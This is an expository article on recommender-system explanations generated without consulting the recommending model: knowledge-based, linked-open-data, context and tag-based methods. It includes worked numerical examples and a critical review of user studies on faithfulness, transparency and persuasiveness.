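# Explaining recommendations without consulting the model: knowledge-based and tag-based explanations and their cost in transparency

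## What a decoupled explanation is and why designers use one

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a large catalogue of films, songs, products or news stories. Many of these systems show a short reason beside the item, such as that the viewer enjoyed a similar film or that friends bought the product. A designer can get that reason by examining the computation that chose the item and reporting what mattered in it. For a decoupled explanation, the designer instead builds the reason without using that computation, from other material such as what the user asked for, the time of day, facts about the item, or tags, the short descriptive labels that users attach to items.

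Vig (2010), in *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces*, gives a typical explanation: the system recommends the film *Fargo* because users have tagged it "quirky" and this user seems to like quirky films. A program could produce that sentence from a table of tags and the user's ratings, without access to the model that chose the film. Most people would still read it as an account of how *Fargo* was chosen, and it might be one.

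### How a recommender arrives at an item

Early recommenders mostly followed one of two approaches. Content-based systems match a film's genre or director with the genres and directors a user has liked. Collaborative filtering ignores descriptions and uses patterns in many people's ratings or behaviour. Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Explainable Recommendation*, trace it to GroupLens, a 1994 news recommender that predicted a reader's rating of a message as a weighted average of the ratings other readers gave it. A later variant, item-based collaborative filtering, predicts a user's rating of an item from the same user's ratings of similar items. It treats two films as similar if the same people tend to rate them alike, whatever the films are about.

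Latent factor models became dominant in the late 2000s. They learn a short list of numbers for each user and each item, and combine the two lists to predict a rating. They predict well, but the numbers have no intuitive meaning. The recommending model is the model, of whatever type, that selects and ranks the items.

### Honest accounts and plausible reasons

Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019) distinguish transparency from justification in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*. Transparency requires an honest account of how the system selected the recommendation, while a justification only has to give a plausible reason why the item suits the user, and that reason may have no connection with the algorithm. *Justification vs. Transparency* (2023), a study of a recommender for scientific papers, makes the same distinction, describing a justification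 as giving the user a conceptual model that may differ from the algorithm's.

Justifications can be defended as explanations. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, point out that "to explain" can mean to make something clear by describing it. In that sense, "It is a funny comedy" is a good explanation even if the system found the film by collaborative filtering, because it helps the user decide. This defence works best when the wording makes no causal claim. "Because you like comedies" is harder to defend, since it suggests that the user's taste for comedies caused the recommendation.

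Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are those that determined the model's output. *FIRE* (2025) describes it as the explanation's grounding in the model's actual decision logic. Faithfulness is narrower than transparency, because a single sentence can be faithful and still leave out most of what happened, whereas transparency requires something closer to a full account. Perceived transparency is how far users say that an explanation shows them how the system works. Researchers often measure it by questionnaire, as in a laboratory study with 105 participants described in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, 2019). Users can report high perceived transparency even when the explanation has revealed nothing about the model.

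Explanations also affect the user's decision. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) notes that their roles range from a legally required afterthought to a means of persuasion. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems*, define persuasiveness as the power of an explanation to make the user more likely to interact with the item. They add that persuasiveness mainly serves the provider and can conflict with transparency, because the features that promote a sale may differ from the features the model used. Effectiveness is how well an explanation helps a user judge correctly whether they will like the item. Tintarev and Masthoff measure it by having the user rate the item based on the explanation, try it, and rate it again. The smaller the gap between the two ratings, the more effective the explanation. If the first rating is much higher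 than the second, the explanation has persuaded the user but misinformed them.

Neither persuasiveness nor effectiveness requires anyone to consult the recommending model. A decoupled explanation could therefore score perfectly on both.

### True of the item, true of the user, true of the model

A user has no direct relation to a film they haven't seen, so an explanation has to connect the two through what Vig calls an intermediary, which can be a film the user already knows, a group of other users, or a feature such as a tag. "Because you like quirky films" links the user to the tag, which Vig calls tag preference, and the tag to the film, which Vig calls tag relevance. The user can see both of these links. The sentence also suggests a third link, between the tag and the model's choice, which the user can't see. Any one of the three can be missing even when the other two are present.

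*Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang, 2026) gives examples of two of the breaks. An explanation that credits Spielberg with a film Nolan directed is false of the item. An explanation that praises the computer-generated effects to someone who liked the film for its plot is false of the user, even though it describes the film correctly. Wang calls this second failure preference inconsistency. It occurs when an explanation promotes a feature that is not among those the user has liked before and that also falls below a threshold on the user's underlying preferences. Nobody can observe those preferences directly, so Wang estimates them from the user's history, and "true of the user" usually means true of such an estimate.

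An explanation is factually accurate if what it says about the item and the user is true, and faithful if what it says about the model is true. (Wang also uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the user's preferences, which blurs this distinction; the older sense concerns only the model.) The distinction matters because users can check some claims but not others. A user who knows the film can notice that the director is wrong, and is the best available authority on their own tastes, but can't tell whether the tag affected the ranking without access to the model.

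### A worked example

An invented case shows how an explanation can be accurate about the item and the user and wrong about the model.

A user has rated films A, B and C above their usual level. On a centred scale, where zero is the user's average rating, A stands at +1, B at +1.5 and C at +1. The user's other ratings are of films with no similarity to the candidates, so they drop out of the calculation. Other people have tagged A and B "quirky" but have not given C that tag. The system has to choose between film F, which carries the tag, and film G, which does not. It uses item-based collaborative filtering in a simple form, multiplying the user's centred rating of each known film by that film's similarity to the candidate and adding up the products:

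score(X) = s(X, A) · r(A) + s(X, B) · r(B) + s(X, C) · r(C)

Here s is the similarity between two films and r the centred rating.

| Known film | Tag "quirky" | Centred rating | Similarity to F | Adds to F | Similarity to G | Adds to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | +1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | yes | +1.5 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | no | +1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score | | | | 1.025 | | 0.80 |

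F wins, and the system displays it with the words "because you like quirky films".

The reason is true of F, which is quirky, and it is a fair description of the user, who rated both quirky films highly. But the tag does not appear in the sum. In a real system, it may often be reflected there indirectly. If people who like one quirky film tend to like the others, their ratings will make quirky films similar to each other, and the tag will be a fairly good summary of those similarities. That does not happen here, because F's similarity to A and to B is only 0.05.

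Deleting ratings shows that the system recommended F because of the rating of C. Without A and B, F scores 0.9 and G scores 0.3, so F still wins. Without C, F falls to 0.125 while G keeps 0.5, so the system would recommend G. Together, A and B added only 0.125 to F's score but 0.5 to G's. So if the model captured a taste for these two quirky films at all, that taste favored G, the film without the tag.

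Chen and colleagues describe a similar measure, the probability of necessity, based on whether the item drops out of the recommendation list when the features cited in the explanation are ignored. If the list contains only one film, ignoring the rating of C removes that film, but ignoring the ratings behind the "quirky" claim does not.

The example scores each film with a plain sum, so a film gains from having one very close neighbour that the user liked. Zhang and Chen instead describe item-based collaborative filtering as a weighted average. That method would divide each total by the sum of its similarities and put G first, at about 1.14 against 1.025 for F.

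A false reason like this is a problem even for a user who enjoys F. Suppose the user grows tired of quirky films and says so, and the system then discards the ratings of A and B. F stays on top, and its lead over G widens from 0.225 to 0.6. The user corrected the wrong thing because of the explanation. Scrutability, the user's ability to find and correct what the system has got wrong about them, has received little attention. Jannach and colleagues report that a review of more than 200 papers on explanations found only seven that concentrated on it.

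### White boxes, black boxes and "post-hoc"

The standard classification of explanations comes from *A Taxonomy for Generating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Friedrich and Zanker, 2011). *Explanations in recommender systems*, a set of textbook slides that draws on it, gives the main dimensions. One is the kind of recommender, which determines what relations between users, items and properties an explanation can use. Another is the category of information in the explanation. A third, which matters most for faithfulness, is whether the explanation procedure treats the recommending model as a white box or a black box.

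Jannach and colleagues distinguish white-box approaches, which extract information from the algorithm and model that produced the recommendation, from black-box approaches, which ignore how the system arrived at the recommendation and explain it from other sources. The old expert systems took the white-box approach by recording which of their rules had fired for a given input and showing those rules to the user. In the film example, a white-box procedure would find the 0.9 in the table and print "because you liked C", while a black-box procedure would look up F's tags.

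The term "black box" is awkward here because in machine learning generally it means a model whose workings people cannot follow, and people can still learn a lot about such a model from outside. An engineer who could not see any of the similarity values in the table could still delete C, run the system again and see that G now ranks first.

The term "post-hoc" causes a similar confusion. It means that a separate procedure generates the explanation after the model has made its recommendation. Buzcu (2024), writing about food recommenders, describes a separate model that examines the recommender's results. Zhang and Chen give the example of a shop that selects products with a complex hybrid model and then adds "70% of your friends bought this item". They insist that such a statement need not be fake. The statistic should be true, even though it is decoupled from the recommendation model.

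The same part of their survey, however, covers methods that do examine the model. LIME, a general technique from 2016, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case, and the coefficients indicate which features mattered. Fast Influence Analysis, from 2019, uses influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to estimate how much each of a user's past interactions affected a latent factor model's prediction, and shows the user the most influential ones. These methods are post-hoc but not decoupled. Their faithfulness still has to be tested, and *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) observes that researchers have scrutinised the fidelity of such general-purpose methods too little and have too few benchmarks for it.

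Some explanations are only partly decoupled from the model. In a 2018 method described by Zhang and Chen, Peake and Wang fed user histories to a matrix factorisation model, the most common type of latent factor model, and collected its recommendations. They then mined the combined data for association rules of the form "people with X get Y". If a rule leads to an item that the model recommended, the system can print "Because you watched X, we recommend Y". The rules depend partly on the model's outputs, but they describe what tends to occur together across all users, and the model may have recommended Y to this user on a different basis. Peake and Wang's measure of fidelity does not detect this, because it is only the share of recommended items that the rules can account for.

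A decoupled explanation can also predate the recommendation. The catalogue may have described a film as "a funny comedy" for years before the system recommended it to anyone.

### Why designers do it

The most common reason given is the complexity of the recommending model. Jannach and colleagues write that matrix factorisation yields lists of uninterpreted weights, and that deep neural networks train large numbers of weights on nodes with no obvious meaning. An accurate report would amount to telling the user that the item scored higher than the others, which Zhang and Chen consider hardly acceptable. According to the textbook slides, full disclosure might not help either. If a neural network recommends a camera, a printout of its computations is useless to the customer, but a comparison of the camera's features with the ones they asked for lets them check the recommendation. The slides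 call this aim validity and note that it does not necessarily depend on transparency.

Screen space matters too. Tintarev and Masthoff mention users scanning a list or holding a phone, and warn that every extra feature slows the decision down. Music services are an extreme case. *Explainability in Music Recommender Systems* (Afchar, Melchiorre and colleagues, 2022) describes how they arrange recommendations in rows that the listener swipes through. The explanation is the row's title, such as "70's soul" or "Because you like artist X", which is too short for a chain of reasoning through several artists and genres. Designers in the industry also prefer to show less because unnecessary information tires people.

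Providers may also want to protect their technology, which Balog and colleagues list among the reasons for offering justifications instead of transparency. Even small details can be sensitive. Afchar and colleagues, several of whom work at the streaming service Deezer, suggest that a company may not want competitors to learn how many months of listening history its system uses.

Their description of an industrial recommender shows another difficulty, which would remain even if the central model were simple. Before the core engine runs, engineers select and transform the data, for instance by grouping ages into brackets or discarding them. After it runs, some rules remove songs the listener has recently been offered, and others enforce contracts or laws, such as the American copyright rules for internet broadcasters. Display size, connection state and track availability can also change the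 result. In the earlier example, if a film H had scored 1.3 but the service had lost the licence to show it, film F would be on the screen because of both the user's rating of C and a lapsed contract. No explanation of F's score would mention H.

To show what a full account would involve, Afchar and colleagues wrote out an "honest" explanation for a single recommended song. In paraphrase, it runs as follows:

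1. The calculation covered only the listener's recent history, perhaps three months, because older listening may no longer be relevant and a longer period would have cost too much to compute.
2. It also used the recent histories of many other listeners, leaving out some with too little or very peculiar activity, to learn which artists resemble each other.
3. In the resulting map, artists lie close together if the same people listen to both.
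4. The listener had played songs by artists close to the recommended one without skipping them, which the system counts as approval.
5. The listener had also explicitly liked similar artists or similar songs.
6. Other songs that might have suited the moment dropped out because the listener had skipped them in an earlier session.
7. The system then sampled songs close to those with positive feedback and far from those with negative feedback.
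8. The song and its artist also got past the remaining filters, for instance against repetition and against artists the listener has blocked.

Afchar and colleagues admit that this explanation is almost provocatively detailed. It still leaves out arbitrary settings, such as how much of a song a person must hear before the play counts. It also exposes guesses that the listener may dispute. People skip songs they love when the moment is wrong, and a listener who read step 4 or step 6 might stop skipping such songs for fear of losing them, which would make the service worse. An explanation can also be false even when it stays close to the system's data. If the catalogue confuses two artists who share a name, "Because you listened to artist X" will be false for someone who listened to the other X.

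Limited space and complexity are reasons to leave out most of the eight steps, and secrecy is a reason not to mention the three months, but none of these requires a designer to name a cause that played no part in the recommendation. A short sentence based on step 4 alone ("you played similar artists to the end") would be incomplete but honest.

The better argument for decoupling is that the faithful alternative can be uninformative. "Because you liked C" is short and true of the model, but the user learns what moved the ranking and almost nothing about F. Afchar and colleagues concede that explanations by example can seem cryptic when the similarity comes from shared listening, which may be coincidence or the result of bad data. The word "quirky" at least describes the film, and may be more useful to someone choosing what to watch tonight.

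## Explanations built from user requests, context and domain knowledge

A fact about an item is most useful to someone who has asked about it. For example, a spa resort's 1,000 beds matter little to a visitor who wants to know whether the water will help a bad back. In 2010 Zanker and Ninaus proposed a way to generate "knowledgeable explanations", which use domain knowledge to give reasons to think an item fits the user's request. Most recommendation models do not contain this knowledge, so it has to come from elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (2017) notes that without it, it is difficult to explain to a particular user the output of a model built on latent patterns.

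### From a requirement to a sentence

The generator reads the user's requirements, the properties of the recommended item, and domain concepts that connect the two. A phone example from Jannach and colleagues shows why it needs the connecting concepts: customers ask for a "light" phone, while catalogues list weights in grams. In outline, the steps are:

1. The customer states a requirement, in this case a light phone.
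2. A rule in the knowledge base turns the requirement into a condition on a property: a light phone weighs less than 150 g.
3. The generator looks up the weight of the recommended phone, say 140 g, and finds that it meets the condition.
4. It fills in a prepared phrase, such as "because you specified that you prefer light-weight models".

Zanker and Ninaus worked with Thermencheck, a website that recommends hot-spring resorts. *Explanations in recommender systems* reproduces some of the site's explanations. According to one, the water is good for one of the visitor's complaints, but nobody knows whether it also cures another. Writing that explanation requires information about the visitor's complaints and the resort's water, and some medical knowledge linking them. Another explanation mentions that the resort serves organic food but no kosher food, though a sales pitch would probably have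 omitted the lack of kosher food.

The generator does not use the recommended resort's score, the weights or ratings behind it, or the other resorts' scores. It would produce the same sentences if a travel agent had picked the resort by hand. It is therefore a black-box procedure in Friedrich and Zanker's taxonomy.

This may not have mattered much on Thermencheck. The slides present the site as an example of both knowledge-based recommendation and knowledge-based explanation, so the facts in the explanations were probably close to the facts used to select the resort. If the same generator explained recommendations from a collaborative filtering model, that overlap would not be guaranteed.

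### A valid argument can name the wrong cause

Even a program that explains its own knowledge-based choices can give the wrong reason for them. In the slides' example, a car has two optional packages. The recreation package includes a rear video camera and the business package includes parking sensors, either of which makes parking easy. The sensors are incompatible with the recreation package, so a customer who orders both packages gets the camera but no sensors.

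When this customer asks why the car is easy to park, the program looks for a set of facts and rules, C′, from which the answer follows logically:

C′ ⊨ (easy parking = yes)

The order for the recreation package, together with the rules about cameras and parking, is enough to deduce that parking is easy. The order for the business package is also enough on its own. If the customer also ordered the recreation package, the car has the camera, and if not, it has the sensors, so parking is easy in both cases. "Because you ordered the business package" is therefore a valid deduction, even though that package is not the reason this car is easy to park.

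The remedy, which the slides credit to a 2004 paper by Friedrich, is to require every solution of C′ to agree with the actual car on the relevant variables. The business-package argument fails this requirement because one of its two cases describes a car with sensors. Deleting inputs one at a time, as with the film ratings earlier, would not have exposed the error, because parking stays easy if the customer cancels either package.

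Friedrich's condition works because the program can compare its argument with the finished configuration, including the camera. A generator given only a neural network's final choice has no such record of what came between the request and the recommendation.

### The spa experiment

Zanker and Ninaus tested their explanations on the live Thermencheck site. *Explaining recommendations*, a set of university lecture slides, describes the design. The experimenters randomly assigned more than 200 participants to a group that saw explanations or a group that saw none. After using the site, participants answered questions about its usability, their experience, and whether they would use it again or recommend it to others. The explanations significantly increased the site's perceived utility, which correlated strongly with the intention to use it again.

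The random split makes the first result fairly convincing. The second is weaker because people who answer one question about a website favourably tend to answer the next one favourably too, and the experimenters did not vary perceived utility independently of the explanations. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the study can't separate the value of explaining a recommendation by the visitor's requirements from the value of showing any relevant text. No group saw an account of how the site ranked the resorts, and the questions didn't measure whether visitors chose better resorts or understood the ranking.

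*The influence of knowledgeable explanations on users' perception of a recommender system* (Zanker, 2012) continued this line of work. Nilashi (2016) groups it with studies that treat explanations mainly as a way to build trust. Users can come to trust a system more without understanding it better, so this type of evidence supports using knowledgeable explanations more than it supports calling them transparent.

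### Finding reasons in linked data

A knowledge base about spa water doesn't contain the facts needed to explain film recommendations. *Linked Open Data-based Explanations for Transparent Recommender Systems* (Musto, Narducci and colleagues, 2018) therefore takes its facts from linked open data, a collection of public datasets that store facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. Its main source is DBpedia, which holds facts from Wikipedia in this form.

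The framework takes two lists as input: the items the user liked and the items the recommender suggested. It matches each title to an entry in DBpedia, collects the properties of every entry, and keeps those that connect a liked item with a recommended one. It then scores the connections and puts the best three into a sentence template. The score of a property p is

score(p) = (α · n(p, L) / |L| + β · n(p, R) / |R|) · IDF(p)

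where L is the list of liked items, R the list of recommended items, and n(p, L) and n(p, R) the number of items in each list that have the property. Musto and colleagues set both weights, α and β, to 0.5. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is a standard measure from text search that is high for rare properties and low for common ones. Without it, "American films" would appear in explanation after explanation.

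In their running example, the user liked *Psycho IV*, *Sherlock Holmes* and *The Prestige*, and the system recommended *Memento* and *Inception*. Christopher Nolan directed one of the three liked films and both recommendations. The rest of the numbers here are invented. Suppose that DBpedia lists two of the liked films and both recommendations as American, and that a catalogue of 8,121 films contains 8 by Nolan and 4,000 American ones. Taking IDF as the base-10 logarithm of the catalogue size divided by the number of films with the property gives:

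| Property | Liked films | Recommended films | Weighted share | IDF | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed by Christopher Nolan | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.667 | 3.01 | 2.00 |
| American film | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.833 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The template then produces "I recommend you Memento since you sometimes like movies whose director is Christopher Nolan", with *The Prestige* as the example. The program chooses "sometimes", "often" or "always" according to how frequently the property occurs in its data. The word "since" is fixed in the template, so it appears whether or not the director influenced the recommendation.

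Under this formula, the reason offered for one film depends partly on the other films in the list. If the system had recommended *Memento* alongside a film by another director, Nolan's score would have dropped from 2.00 to 1.25, although neither *Memento* nor the user had changed.

An extended version also uses broader properties that link the basic properties to each other. For example, *Memento* and *Psycho IV* have different directors, but both are films about psychiatry. The framework scores a broader property by adding up the scores of the basic properties it covers and multiplying the sum by the broader property's IDF. This finds more connections, but some are remote. In the running example, the user is told that they like films whose director won an Edgar Award, a prize for mystery writing, although few people choose films on that basis. *Enhancing explanations in recommender systems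 with knowledge graphs* (Lully, Laublet and colleagues, 2018) lists poor intelligibility and the failure to filter out such entities among the shortcomings of explanations made from semantic data.

The first step can introduce factual errors because the framework takes the first DBpedia entry that matches a title and does not distinguish between works with the same name. An explanation could therefore credit a remake with the original's director.

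### What the 680-person study found

Musto and colleagues tested the framework with 680 people in films, books and music. Each participant rated at least three items in each domain and received recommendations from one of three algorithms, assigned at random:

- Personalized PageRank, which spreads weight through a graph starting from the items the user liked
- a content-based recommender that compared plot summaries or artist descriptions from Wikipedia
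- collaborative filtering based on the 100 most similar users

Chance also decided whether they saw basic or broader explanations. They answered questions about the top recommendation on a five-point scale, sampled the item through a trailer, an excerpt or some songs, and rated it again. To measure transparency, the questionnaire asked for agreement with "I understood why this movie was recommended to me". The average scores were:

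| Domain | Properties | PageRank | Content-based | Collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Basic | 3.80 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Films | Broader | 3.82 | 3.64 | 3.63 |
| Books | Basic | 3.80 | 3.60 | 3.13 |
| Books | Broader | 3.79 | 3.70 | 3.39 |
| Music | Basic | 3.63 | 3.56 | 3.03 |
| Music | Broader | 3.89 | 3.55 | 3.32 |

Musto and colleagues compared the algorithms in 18 pairings and found only one significant difference in transparency, between PageRank and collaborative filtering for books with basic properties. They found no significant differences in effectiveness, measured as the gap between ratings before and after sampling the item. Persuasiveness and trust varied somewhat more. They concluded that the explanations work independently of the algorithm.

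That conclusion is a little too strong, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. In music with basic properties, PageRank scored 0.60 higher than collaborative filtering, and the paper counts this as no difference. Yet it reports a smaller gap of 0.29, between basic and broader explanations of collaborative recommendations, as significant. The whole session also covered all three domains in less than five minutes, so the second ratings rest on very brief samples.

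The claim that broader properties improve effectiveness has even weaker support. Averaged over the algorithms, the gap between the two ratings shrank for books, from 0.65 to 0.57, but grew for films, from 0.54 to 0.59, and for music, from 0.54 to 0.60.

Still, the framework is portable. A company could replace its recommendation model and keep the explanation software, and users would rate the explanations about as highly. This is very useful for a business that changes its model often.

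The same property limits what the explanations can reveal. If two algorithms recommend the same list to the same user, the framework produces the same reasons for both, apart from random variation in wording. Someone who already knows what the user liked and what the system recommended therefore learns nothing more from the explanation about which algorithm produced the list. This follows from the framework's design. The ratings alone could not have shown it, because users might like three quite different and faithful explanations equally well.

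Musto and colleagues acknowledge that their framework explains why users might like an item, not how the algorithm works. Their questionnaire nonetheless asked whether people understood why the system had recommended the item, and people tended to agree that they did. This measured perceived transparency, which can differ greatly from actual transparency, as the results for collaborative filtering show. Collaborative filtering makes no use of directors or genres. Explanations with broader properties still significantly raised its transparency scores for books and music, although they gave users no more information about the neighbours whose ratings had produced the recommendation.

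The algorithm still affects the explanations in one way, their length. For books, the framework found an average of 3.00 shared properties to cite for content-based recommendations but only 1.83 for collaborative ones. A short explanation can therefore suggest that the recommendation was based on something other than the properties cited. Adding broader properties raised the collaborative average to 2.32, which made length a weaker clue.

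### Time, place and mood

An explanation can cite context just as it cites a user's requirements, though the system often obtains the context without asking the user. *Interpreting Contextual Effects By Contextual Modeling In Recommender Systems* (2017) gives the example of a user who rates the same film 3 when watching alone at home at the weekend and 5 at the cinema with a girlfriend. A context-aware model learns from such differences to predict how the user would rate the film in another situation, such as at home with the family on a weekday. If the cinema setting raises the film's predicted rating, the explanation "a good one for the cinema" reports something the model used.

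Context can also act as a filter. Hasan and Bunescu (2025), in *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems*, describe a restaurant recommender that filters by location and opening hours. "Open now, near you" is an accurate explanation for such a system, but it doesn't explain why the system recommended this restaurant over others that were open nearby.

A streaming service could rank films with a model that ignores the time and still print "for your Friday evening" above the row every Friday after six. Engineers can easily check for this by changing the time and keeping everything else fixed. If the same films appear in the same order for Tuesday morning, the label doesn't explain the ranking. Viewers can't run this test because their viewing history will have changed by Tuesday. In mixed cases, the time determines which row goes at the top of the screen but doesn't affect the films in it.

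*Frappe* (2015) concluded that contextual data which improved an app recommender's predictions did not always help to explain them. The recommender, itself a mobile app, displayed messages such as "Recommended because your current situation is: Afternoon, Barcelona, Spain", which some users found too generic. The same message could accompany any app recommended in Barcelona that afternoon, so it doesn't explain why one app ranked above another.

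Leaving out context can also mislead. *Context-aware explainable recommendations over knowledge graphs* (2023) points out that most explanations stay the same for a given user in every situation. If the film's rating rose from 3 to 5 because of who the user was with at the cinema, "because you like comedies" leaves out the deciding factor. Similarly, Recio-Garcia (2018) notes that route planners show traffic on the map without connecting it to the reason for the suggested route.

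Mood is harder to check than time or place, because the system has to infer it or ask the user. MoodPlay, a music recommender described in *Content-driven Music Recommendation* (2021), avoids this problem by letting listeners change their recommendations as they move around a map of artists arranged by mood tags. It initially places listeners near artists they have chosen and recommends music using similarity in both mood and sound. The mood terms on the map therefore help produce the recommendations as well as explain them, but they describe the artists' music rather than how the listener feels.

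### What a comparison of features can settle

Defenders of these methods can concede that the reasons do not come from the model and still defend them by appealing to validity, the aim behind the camera example in the textbook slides. The buyer can check the camera's features against the request, however the camera was chosen.

Some evidence suggests that features help. In the 105-person laboratory study that Jannach and colleagues summarise, tag clouds describing a film's features were among the most effective explanations. Participants' ratings based on the tag clouds differed little, on average, from those they gave after seeing the film's details and trailer. They overestimated films most when told only how many other users had rated the film highly.

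Tintarev and Masthoff tested whether it helps to choose features to suit the buyer. They asked 47 people to rate cameras from short descriptions and again after reading Amazon reviews, which stood in for using the camera. Some people saw the three features they had said mattered most to them, and others always saw type, brand and price. People liked the personalised descriptions more, scoring them 3.27 out of 7 against 2.38, and almost everyone who read them felt able to rate the camera. But personalisation did not make these first ratings more accurate. They changed by an average of 1.88 points after the reviews, against 1.14 for the standard descriptions.

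This is an imperfect test of the slides' argument because the descriptions listed features without saying whether those features met a requirement. But it undermines the assumption that people judge better when they see the features they care about. The cameras were also selected at random, so the explanations had no recommending model to be transparent about.

The slides' own camera data show what a comparison leaves open. Suppose a buyer wants to pay less than 160 and have a screen larger than 2.4 inches. Two of the eight cameras qualify:

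| Camera | Price | Screen (inches) | Zoom | Video | Waterproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 148 | 2.5 | 4x | No | Yes |
| p5 | 151 | 3.0 | 3x | Yes | No |

In the slides, the system recommends p5 because this buyer cares much more about the screen than the price. A recommender of this type scores each camera C against a query Q by adding up how well each attribute a matches, weighted by its importance to the buyer, as *Explaining recommendations* sets out:

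sim(C, Q) = Σ wₐ · simₐ(C, Q)

With such a system, "p5 has the larger screen, and screen size matters most to you" is both a useful comparison and the real reason for the recommendation. If a neural network made the choice, the same sentence would still help the buyer, but it might not give the real reason.

The simpler statement that a camera meets both requirements is true of both p1 and p5, so it can't explain why either came first. Yet the slides' definition of transparency includes information about why the system preferred one item to another. Buzcu reports the stricter view that a system cannot count as transparent at all if its explanations have no connection to the model's decision process. A shop could put p1 first because it earned more on each sale and still print the same two ticks beside it, and both ticks would be correct.

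## Explanations built from tags

Few people could list their requirements for a film the way a camera buyer can name a maximum price, but the tags users have already written give designers a vocabulary for taste. *Tagsplanations* (Vig, Sen and Riedl, 2009) used tags to explain recommendations on MovieLens, a research website where people rate films. Each "tagsplanation" lists several tags. Beside each tag, a row of stars, rounded to the nearest half, shows the user's preference for the tag, and a bar shows the tag's relevance to the film.

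### How much a user likes a tag

Users seldom tell a website how much they like quirky films, so the program has to estimate it from their ratings of films that carry the tag. Sen, Vig and Riedl (2009), in *Tagommenders*, a paper on recommending films through tags, give a simple version of the estimate, a weighted average:

pref(u, t) = Σ w(m, t) · r(u, m) / Σ w(m, t)

The sums run over the films m that carry tag t and that user u has rated. The rating is r, and w is a weight for how much the tag matters to that film. Without weights, a film that one person casually tagged would count as much as a film that is all about the tag's subject. On MovieLens, nearly a quarter of the tags applied to *Gone in 60 Seconds* were "cars", compared with one of the 36 applied to *Cast Away*.

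Suppose Maria has rated three films tagged "quirky", giving them 5, 4 and 2 stars, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Her preference for the tag is

(0.5 · 5 + 0.3 · 4 + 0.1 · 2) / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 3.9 / 0.9 = 4.33

and the screen shows four and a half stars. A plain average would have given 3.67, or three and a half stars.

Sen and colleagues compared estimates of this kind with 118,017 answers from 995 MovieLens users, who were asked how much they would like films with particular tags. Estimates from star ratings matched the answers better than estimates from clicks, searches or the tags that people had applied themselves. But 28% of the answers were "unsure", which left no stated preference to compare. The estimate can also be out of date. Vig imagines a user called Fred who gave high ratings to zombie films he saw as a child and has since lost interest in them. The formula would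 still estimate that Fred strongly likes zombies.

### How well a tag fits a film

One could measure tag relevance by counting the people who applied the tag to the film. Vig and colleagues used ratings instead. If users who like action films tend to rate *Die Hard* highly, "action" is relevant to *Die Hard*. Relevance is then the correlation, across users, between liking for the tag and rating of the film. In the usual Pearson form it is

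rel(t, i) = Σ (p − p̄)(r − r̄) / √( Σ (p − p̄)² · Σ (r − r̄)² )

where the sums run over the users who have rated film i, p is a user's preference for the tag, r is that user's rating of the film, and p̄ and r̄ are the averages. The result lies between −1 and 1. Sen and colleagues use a close variant that subtracts each user's own average rating, so that generous raters do not distort it.

Here are invented figures for five users and the film *Fargo*:

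| User | Preference for "quirky" | Preference for "Minnesota" | Rating of *Fargo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Every column averages 3. For "quirky", the products of the deviations are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. The squared deviations add up to 10 in both columns, so the relevance is 8 / √(10 · 10) = 0.8. For "Minnesota", the products are −1, 2, 0, −2 and 1, which add up to 0, so the relevance is 0.

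The second tag describes *Fargo* well, since much of the film takes place in Minnesota. It gets no relevance because liking films set there doesn't predict liking this one. Vig defines tag relevance as how strongly a tag describes an item, but the correlation is closer to a measure of how well the tag predicts who will like the film.

The calculation can also inflate the correlation, because *Fargo* carries the tag "quirky" and a user's rating of *Fargo* can enter both sides. If *Fargo* were the only film with the tag, the two columns would be identical and the relevance would be 1, whatever the tag was. An engineer can avoid this by leaving *Fargo* out when estimating the preferences.

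### Choosing which tags to show

A popular film can have dozens of tags, and a good reason needs one that the user likes and that fits the film. One option is to multiply a score for how much the user likes the tag by a score for how well it fits. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) does this for groups, multiplying each member's weight for a category by the item's weight for it and averaging the results. For a single user, the average is the product itself. Maria's score for "quirky" would be 4.33 × 0.8 = 3.47, while "Minnesota" would score zero even if she gave that tag five stars.

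If preferences run from one to five, multiplying preference by relevance can rank a tag Maria hates above one she likes. A one-star tag with a relevance of 0.9 scores 0.9, while a four-star tag with a relevance of 0.2 scores 0.8. Subtracting her average preference first would solve this. Vig and colleagues displayed both figures, let users combine them, and tested different ways of sorting the list.

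Two related projects from the same research group show how to remove tags that should never reach the list. Sen and colleagues kept only films with at least five different tags and tags that appeared on at least five films. Removing a film can push one of its tags below the limit, so they repeated the pruning until every remaining film and tag qualified. They also estimated each tag's quality from signals such as how many people had applied it or searched for it. Movie Tuner, a later MovieLens tool that Vig describes, limits how similar any two tags on the screen can be, so near-duplicates don't appear together.

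### What MovieLens users said

Vig and colleagues tested four versions of the display in a survey on MovieLens:

- RelSort showed both figures and sorted the tags by relevance.
- PrefSort showed both figures and sorted the tags by preference.
- RelOnly showed only relevance.
- PrefOnly showed only preference.

The same participants rated how well each of the four versions helped them understand why the system had recommended a film, decide whether they would like it, and judge whether it suited their current mood. RelSort did best, and over 80% of those who evaluated it agreed that it helped with each of the three.

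Of the two figures, preference mattered more for understanding the recommendation, relevance mattered more for matching a film to a mood, and they mattered about equally for deciding. The mood result makes sense because someone who wants a funny film tonight already knows whether they like comedies and needs to know how funny this one is.

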